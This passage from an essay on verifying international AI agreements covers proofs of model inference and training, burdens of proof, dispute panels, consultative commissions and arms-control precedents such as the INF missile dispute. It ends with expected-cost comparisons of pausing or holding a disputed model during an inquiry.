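Fast proofs differ in how well they protect secrets. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. An agreement with 3,000 checks a year would reach that number in under seven years. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment to a model can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts a 388-second proof to milliseconds by relying on statistical assumptions, but it must show the verifier some of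 the weights.

An honest developer may also be unable to produce a proof. The leading systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which does not always choose the same words as the original. Solberg's whole-number version agreed with the original's first choice 86 per cent of the time. Unless the developer served the whole-number version to its customers, some true records would have no proof. Song points out that these gaps would leak information too. Whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model, so a verifier who asks often enough can learn from the pattern of refusals, as with the silent enclave.

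Song's method leaves the developer's software unchanged and proves randomly chosen pieces of the real calculation, with an allowance for rounding. The test wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest arithmetic. By default, however, it accepts a reply even if just under half of the computation behind it was wrong. Lowering that share to a tenth would take 2,073 samples per reply instead of 315. Song has not yet proved that the fastest version keeps the secrets hidden.

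Proofs of training are further behind than proofs of everyday use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes between 16 and 131 seconds to prove a training challenge of 512 tokens, on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Even if proving training took only about 50 times the original computation, as Solberg's proofs of everyday use do, proving the whole invented run would occupy its 10,000 chips for almost ten years. Proving 22 of its 1,000 segments would take them 77 days.

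Narrowing the dispute first and then proving only the disputed part would take much less computation. In a run of a million steps, each step would have taken about six seconds, and the same chips would need about five minutes to prove one. *NanoZK* (2026) already divides proofs in a similar way for everyday use, committing to the values that pass between a model's layers and proving each layer separately, though so far only for small models. The proof would also have to reproduce the original chips' rounding exactly, and Cankaya describes doing that inside a zero-knowledge proof as an open and intricate problem.

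## Who decides, and what happens while the dispute lasts

Some failed verdicts will remain unexplained after the prover has answered every question, the inspections have ended and both sides have tested the program. The agreement then has to settle who bears the consequences of the doubt. It could treat a prover that can't clear itself as having broken the agreement. It could leave the decision to a neutral body that must reach a stated standard of proof. Or it could let each government judge for itself, with a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties discuss ambiguous findings in private.

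### Why the response needs planning

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the American arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He returned to the subject in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) summarises and updates in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

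Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which put the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty, from punitive ones, which go further. Restorative measures alone are a weak deterrent. Suppose a cheater gains 5 if undetected and nothing if caught, because the other side cancels the gain. Even with a 90 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worth 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for honesty. Adding a penalty of 10 for being caught lowers the average value of cheating to −8.5.

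If a state trained a forbidden AI model, even restoring the balance could take months. If the injured state responded by training a similar model with 10^26 operations, it would need about 117 days on 10,000 chips at the speed of the invented run. The cheating state would be using its own model in the meantime.

Punishing a violation also hurts the government that does it. Iklé expected a wronged government that retaliated to face higher defence spending and a faster arms race, and thought it might hold back to protect other policies. Such a government has a motive to find the evidence inconclusive. That would be harder to do if the agreement already specified the response. In Daley's hypothetical US-China agreement on large training runs, the two countries decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

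### Counting doubt against the prover

The best argument for putting the burden of proof on the prover is that the prover controls the evidence and decides how many copies of the logs to keep and how carefully to label them. A cheating developer would lose its logs on purpose if that excused a failed verdict. Treating lost logs as a violation would lead even careless developers to keep spare copies.

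*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies this reasoning to chips. If its technical body can't get enough assurance that a set of chips is not doing forbidden work, the owner must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation. Inspectors or some other approved method must then confirm that the chips stay off. Governments may find this easier to accept than a presumption of guilt, because the owner loses permission to run the chips without being accused of cheating.

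An innocent party may have no explanation to give. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq 30 days to declare all its banned weapons programmes, and warned that omissions combined with a failure to cooperate would count as a further breach. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so it couldn't show inspectors what had become of them. The American government treated the gaps as signs of hidden stocks, and cited ambiguous evidence of its own, such as aluminium tubes that it said were for enriching uranium.

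On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began 13 days later. American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. A developer with a corrupted log could be in a similar position, although its commitments would show which records were missing and when it had made those records.

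Refusal is simpler, because the prover chooses it. If the agreement makes refusal a procedural breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the verifier only has to show that it made a valid request and the prover refused it. North Korea's refusal to let inspectors see its waste sites would have been such a breach even if the sites had contained nothing suspicious.

The penalty for refusing an inspection has to exceed the loss a guilty prover expects from allowing it. Suppose the penalty for a proven violation is 10 and an inspection would expose a guilty prover 80 per cent of the time. The prover then expects to lose 8 by admitting the inspectors, so it will refuse if the penalty for refusing is 3 and admit them if it is 9. With the penalty at 9, an innocent prover would also admit them if it would lose secrets worth 4, but it would refuse if the secrets were worth 12, so refusal doesn't prove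 guilt even when the penalty is high.

### Letting a neutral body decide

A neutral body avoids making either side the judge in its own case. It also has to state how sure it must be before ruling against the prover. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges avoid quantifying but which is commonly read as 90 per cent or more. American courts also have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, often put at about 75 per cent. A prover with a 70 per cent probability of guilt would therefore lose under the civil standard and win under the other two.

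The standard of proof should depend on which mistake is worse, and by how much. If punishing an innocent prover does as much harm as letting a guilty one go, the body should act when the probability of guilt is above 50 per cent. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold should be 75 per cent, and if nine times as much, 90 per cent.

The International Court of Justice dealt with secret and missing evidence in its first case, the Corfu Channel dispute. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and Britain couldn't directly prove that Albania knew about the minefield. In 1949 the court held that a state in this position may rely more freely on indirect evidence, because it can't investigate on another state's territory, but that the evidence must still leave no reasonable doubt. The court concluded that Albania must have known, because it had kept a close watch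 on the channel. Britain had refused to produce some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal.

The court's rules also say that a state does not automatically lose by staying away. The judges must still satisfy themselves that the claim against it is well founded. An AI panel that followed this practice would treat a refusal much more leniently than a rule that presumes guilt would.

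Speed is a more serious problem. The United States, France and Britain bombed Syria within a week of the chlorine attack on Douma. Almost five years later, in January 2023, the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. It took this long partly because the convention's members gave the organisation the power to name culprits in Syria only after the attack. A panel that already existed, with the evidence stored in an enclave, should be able to work much faster.

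A great power may ignore even a prompt ruling. The United States withdrew from a case that Nicaragua had brought at the International Court of Justice, lost in 1986, and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the 2016 award as void. Neither country seems likely to shut down a valuable AI project on a panel's orders.

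A ruling could still influence everyone else. Iklé wanted evidence of a violation to "impress the public as authoritative and impartial", because allies have to support any penalties. Roberts describes how the United States lost credibility with its allies over its claims in the 1980s that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and later over its reasons for bombing a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. A neutral finding would make it harder for them to use doubts about the evidence as an excuse.

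In arbitration between states, each side often picks one or two members of the panel, and those members or an outside official pick the rest. A state that dislikes the way a case is going may then refuse to appoint anybody. The United States used a similar tactic at the World Trade Organization, where it blocked new members of the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 as a result. An AI agreement could avoid this by filling the panel before the first check and naming reserves.

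### Letting governments judge, and helping them talk

The strongest argument for leaving the judgement to governments is that they will make it anyway. A commission can at least give them accurate information and time to change course without embarrassment.

The best-documented example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in December 1972 to handle questions about their agreements on nuclear missiles and missile defences. Each country appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a team of advisers, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission could not rule on anything. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) describes eight questions that the United States had raised and six from the Soviet side. Some ended with an explanation and others with a change in behaviour:

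- In 1973 the Americans saw new silos at Soviet missile sites, which would have been illegal if they were for missiles. The Soviets said that they were launch-control centres. American intelligence came to agree, and the United States closed the matter in 1977.
- A Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles during tests, which could have been a step towards a forbidden defence system. The Soviets denied any breach, but the tracking soon stopped.
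- The Soviets missed a deadline in 1976 for dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted it before the Americans could complain and promised to finish by 1 June. They also agreed that no more submarines with replacement missiles would start sea trials until then.
- The Soviets deployed a missile called the SS-19, which was too big to be a "light" missile by the American definition. But they had never accepted that definition. The two sides moved the question to the talks on their next treaty, where they agreed on limits by weight.

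The United States changed its behaviour too. From 1973 it had been covering missile silos with shelters of about 2,700 square feet during construction work, and the Soviets complained that these hid the silos from satellites. The Americans said the shelters only kept out the weather, but they cut them to about half the size in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

Privacy made these concessions easier. Neither commissioner could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, told the committee that the two sides could therefore clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that there had been a violation. A government could also stop a disputed activity without appearing to confess. The American side reported any resulting understandings to several congressional committees. Graybeal added that the consent rule gave the commissioners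 no veto over their governments, so the American government could still publish if it thought secrecy was doing harm.

Some suspicions never reached the commission. In 1975 the American government examined signs that the Soviets might be blinding its satellites with something like a laser. The cause turned out to be several large fires along broken gas pipelines.

Graybeal and the other witness, Robert Buchheim, had reasons to present the commission favourably. Both had run the American side of it, and the Senate was deciding whether to approve a new treaty that relied on it. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator and a critic of the treaties, complained that the debate about Soviet violations had become quibbling over technical and legal trivia while nobody examined the military balance.

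The commission did worse with a large and deliberate violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards. The Soviets said this one was for tracking objects in space, and years of talks in the commission did not settle the dispute.

The Americans then applied political pressure. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* told the delegation to a 1988 review of the treaty to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar. An American official warned the Soviet negotiator that the review would end without a joint statement unless they resolved the issue, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side offered to modify the radar. In September 1989 it agreed to take the radar down, and a month later it publicly admitted that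 the radar had broken the treaty.

Later commissions also depended on relations between the governments. The Standing Consultative Commission was still useful in 1997, when it finished detailed talks on the boundary between permitted and forbidden missile defences (Disarmament Diplomacy, *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement*, 1997). The Bilateral Consultative Commission of New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty, agreed each year on which missile-test data to exchange. It also gave Russia a place to argue that US conversions of some submarine launchers and bombers were reversible. Russia postponed a commission meeting in November 2022, during the war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later.

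The United States and China have no such commission for AI. Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that their earlier talks turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They conclude from the two countries' regular talks on safety at sea that such talks can last if they are regular and narrow in scope, and both sides see some value in them. A commission that dealt only with failed verification verdicts, and met on fixed dates whether or not there were any, would fit that description.

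### The missile nobody could measure

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile shows what can happen when governments judge for themselves and the talks fail. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. After that, a country that suspected a violation could call a meeting of the treaty's Special Verification Commission but couldn't demand to see a missile.

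The United States raised its concerns privately in 2013. In July 2014 it announced that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a forbidden range. It didn't publicly name the missile or say how it knew, because details of the tests could have revealed to Russia what American sensors could detect. Russia said that the Americans had produced no evidence and that it didn't know which missile they meant.

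The United States gave Russia more information in private, including the coordinates of tests and the names of companies that made the missile. The two countries discussed the matter in the Special Verification Commission in 2016, at its first meeting in 13 years, and again in 2017. Russia made its own complaints, including a claim that the launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles.

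The United States publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 in late 2017. Russia then admitted the missile existed but said its range was legal. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained how the Russians had disguised the programme. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a banned weapon. Coats did not release the underlying data.

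In December NATO's foreign ministers agreed that Russia was in violation. Some allies had been cautious until they received more detailed intelligence, and by then the United States had already said it would leave the treaty.

On 23 January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers and journalists a launcher and the tube that holds the 9M729 missile. A general said the missile could fly 480 kilometres, ten less than an older model, because its warhead was heavier. The United States and several of its main allies stayed away. They would have learned little about the range from a closed tube, because range depends on things such as how much fuel the missile carries. Seeing inside the missile would have settled the dispute only if there were also some way to show that it was the same as those in service and those used in the tests.

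The United States demanded that Russia destroy the missiles and launchers, and Russia refused. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. In the five years after the public accusation, Russia had gone from testing the missile to equipping several battalions with it. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using the type of launcher that Russia had complained about.

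A fail verdict from an enclave would avoid some of this trouble, because the verifier would have no spy or satellite to protect. The prover's commitments would also link the records it produced to the disputed run, a link the Russian display lacked. But if the verifier suspected an undeclared run because of something its spies had heard, it would have to choose, as the Americans did, between convincing others and protecting its sources.

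### What to stop during the inquiry

An inquiry gives a guilty prover time to finish what it was doing. A developer with 100,000 chips, each working as fast as those in the invented run, could complete a forbidden run of 10^26 operations in 12 days. If nobody stopped the machines during a 30-day inquiry, the developer could complete two such runs.

Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. That would stop a violation on declared machines but not on hidden ones, and it couldn't recover a copy of a model that had already been moved out of the data center.

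A pause is expensive for an innocent prover. Baker and colleagues assume in another calculation that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour. At that price, idling 10,000 chips for 30 days would waste about $14 million, and idling 200,000 would waste $288 million. The lost time might matter more, since competitors would keep working.

In the invented case the training is over, so a narrower measure might be enough. The prover could stop using and training the disputed model and seal its weights under locks from both sides, while the rest of the data centre kept running. The random checks could confirm that the model was not running on the declared machines. This resembles the Soviet promise to hold back certain submarines until the old launchers were gone.

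The best choice depends on how likely a violation is. Suppose that a 30-day pause of the whole site costs an innocent prover 10, and that letting a guilty one carry on does 40 worth of harm. Holding back the one model costs an innocent prover 1 but prevents only half the harm. The average cost of each choice is then:

| Probability of a violation | Do nothing | Hold the model | Pause the whole site |
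|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.6 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| 32% | 12.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 28.0 | 14.3 | 3.0 |

With these figures, doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when the probability of guilt is below about 5 per cent, holding the model does from there to about 31 per cent, and pausing the site does above that. If letting a guilty prover carry on did ten times as much harm, pausing the whole site would have the lowest expected loss even at 9 per cent. Two governments that agree on the probability could therefore still disagree about the pause because they have different fears about AI.

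The calculation also includes costs to both sides, but a verifier deciding alone would have little reason to consider the prover's costs and may even see a rival's idle chips as a benefit. A $14 million bill for a mistaken pause would hardly deter it. A better deterrent would be to make the verifier idle the same amount of its own computing power if the prover turned out to be innocent. The pause should also end after a fixed period unless someone other than the verifier renews it.

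A temporary hold needs less proof than a penalty because it is easier to reverse. The agreement could require the prover to put the model on hold once a failed verdict has gone unexplained for a few days, but require much stronger evidence before anyone penalizes the prover.

Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the whole penalty with some probability, when the evidence is inconclusive. They want to deter a prover from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. Suppose five fails each have a 32 per cent chance of reflecting a real violation. A panel that judged each one separately and required a probability above 50 per cent would clear the prover every time. Yet if the five were independent, the chance that at least one reflected a real violation would be about 85 per cent.

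If a full penalty were 10, a partial one could be 3.2 for each such fail, or 16 for the five. Drawing lots would give the same total on average, but a government is very unlikely to accept punishment by lottery. Partial penalties also fall on innocent provers, so they should be easy to reverse. For example, a prover could lose some of its computing allowance for the following year and get it back if new evidence cleared the prover. The panel should also look at related fails together, which would deal with much of the problem without punishing anyone on weak evidence.

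### The invented case under each rule

Suppose the prover's run of 6 × 10^25 operations fails the check, and the agreement sets the following deadlines. The prover acknowledges the verdict within 36 hours and offers an explanation within five days, as in the draft treaty. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the verifier, the prover holds back the model from day 5. The prover files any bug claims by day 14, and the two sides finish testing patches by day 28. Inspectors and assessors finish by day 42, and a neutral panel, if the agreement provides for one, rules by day 70.

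The rules give the same result if the inquiry finds a clear answer. They differ when it doesn't:

| What is known on day 42 | Doubt counts against the prover | A panel decides what is more likely than not | Each government judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug caused the fail, and the corrected rerun passed | Cleared on day 28 | Cleared on day 28 | Probably cleared |
| One stretch won't replay; 32% chance of a violation | Violation on day 42 | No violation by day 70 | Depends on the verifier |
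| Nothing explains the total; 70% chance of a violation | Violation on day 42 | Violation by day 70 | Verifier says violation, prover denies it |
| The prover refused the inspectors | Violation on day 42 | Procedural breach by day 70 | Verifier draws its own conclusion |
| The run began from last year's model | Violation on day 42 | Panel interprets the rule by day 70 | Commission negotiates a definition |

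A stretch of computation that can't be reproduced on replay is the hardest case for an innocent prover. If a faulty chip corrupted the stretch and left no trace, counting doubt against the prover means punishing it for bad luck. The panel clears the prover, but it would also clear a guilty one with the same evidence. If governments judge for themselves, the result may depend on how good their relations are at the time.

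In the case of the unexplained total, the outcome depends on the panel's standard of proof. A panel that was 70 per cent confident of a violation would clear the prover if it required either clear and convincing evidence or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The prover would then get its model back, and the verifier might leave the agreement as a result.

A consultative commission is best suited to the dispute over last year's model, because nobody has hidden anything and the two governments only need to agree on what counts as one run. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually reached a similar agreement on what counted as a heavy missile. A panel could also interpret the rule, but the losing side might resent being bound by a meaning it had never accepted. Counting doubt against the prover makes little sense here, because more evidence from the prover wouldn't resolve it.

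An agreement can use different rules for different situations, and the draft treaty contains a version of all three. Owners must switch off chips that nobody can verify, and an executive council decides whether there has been a violation. But any state with "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence may act alone as a last resort, including by cyber sabotage and military strikes. The council reviews such an action only afterwards.

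The drafters say they set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling before acting. A panel that takes 70 days would therefore work only if the verifier believed the model was safely locked away in the meantime.
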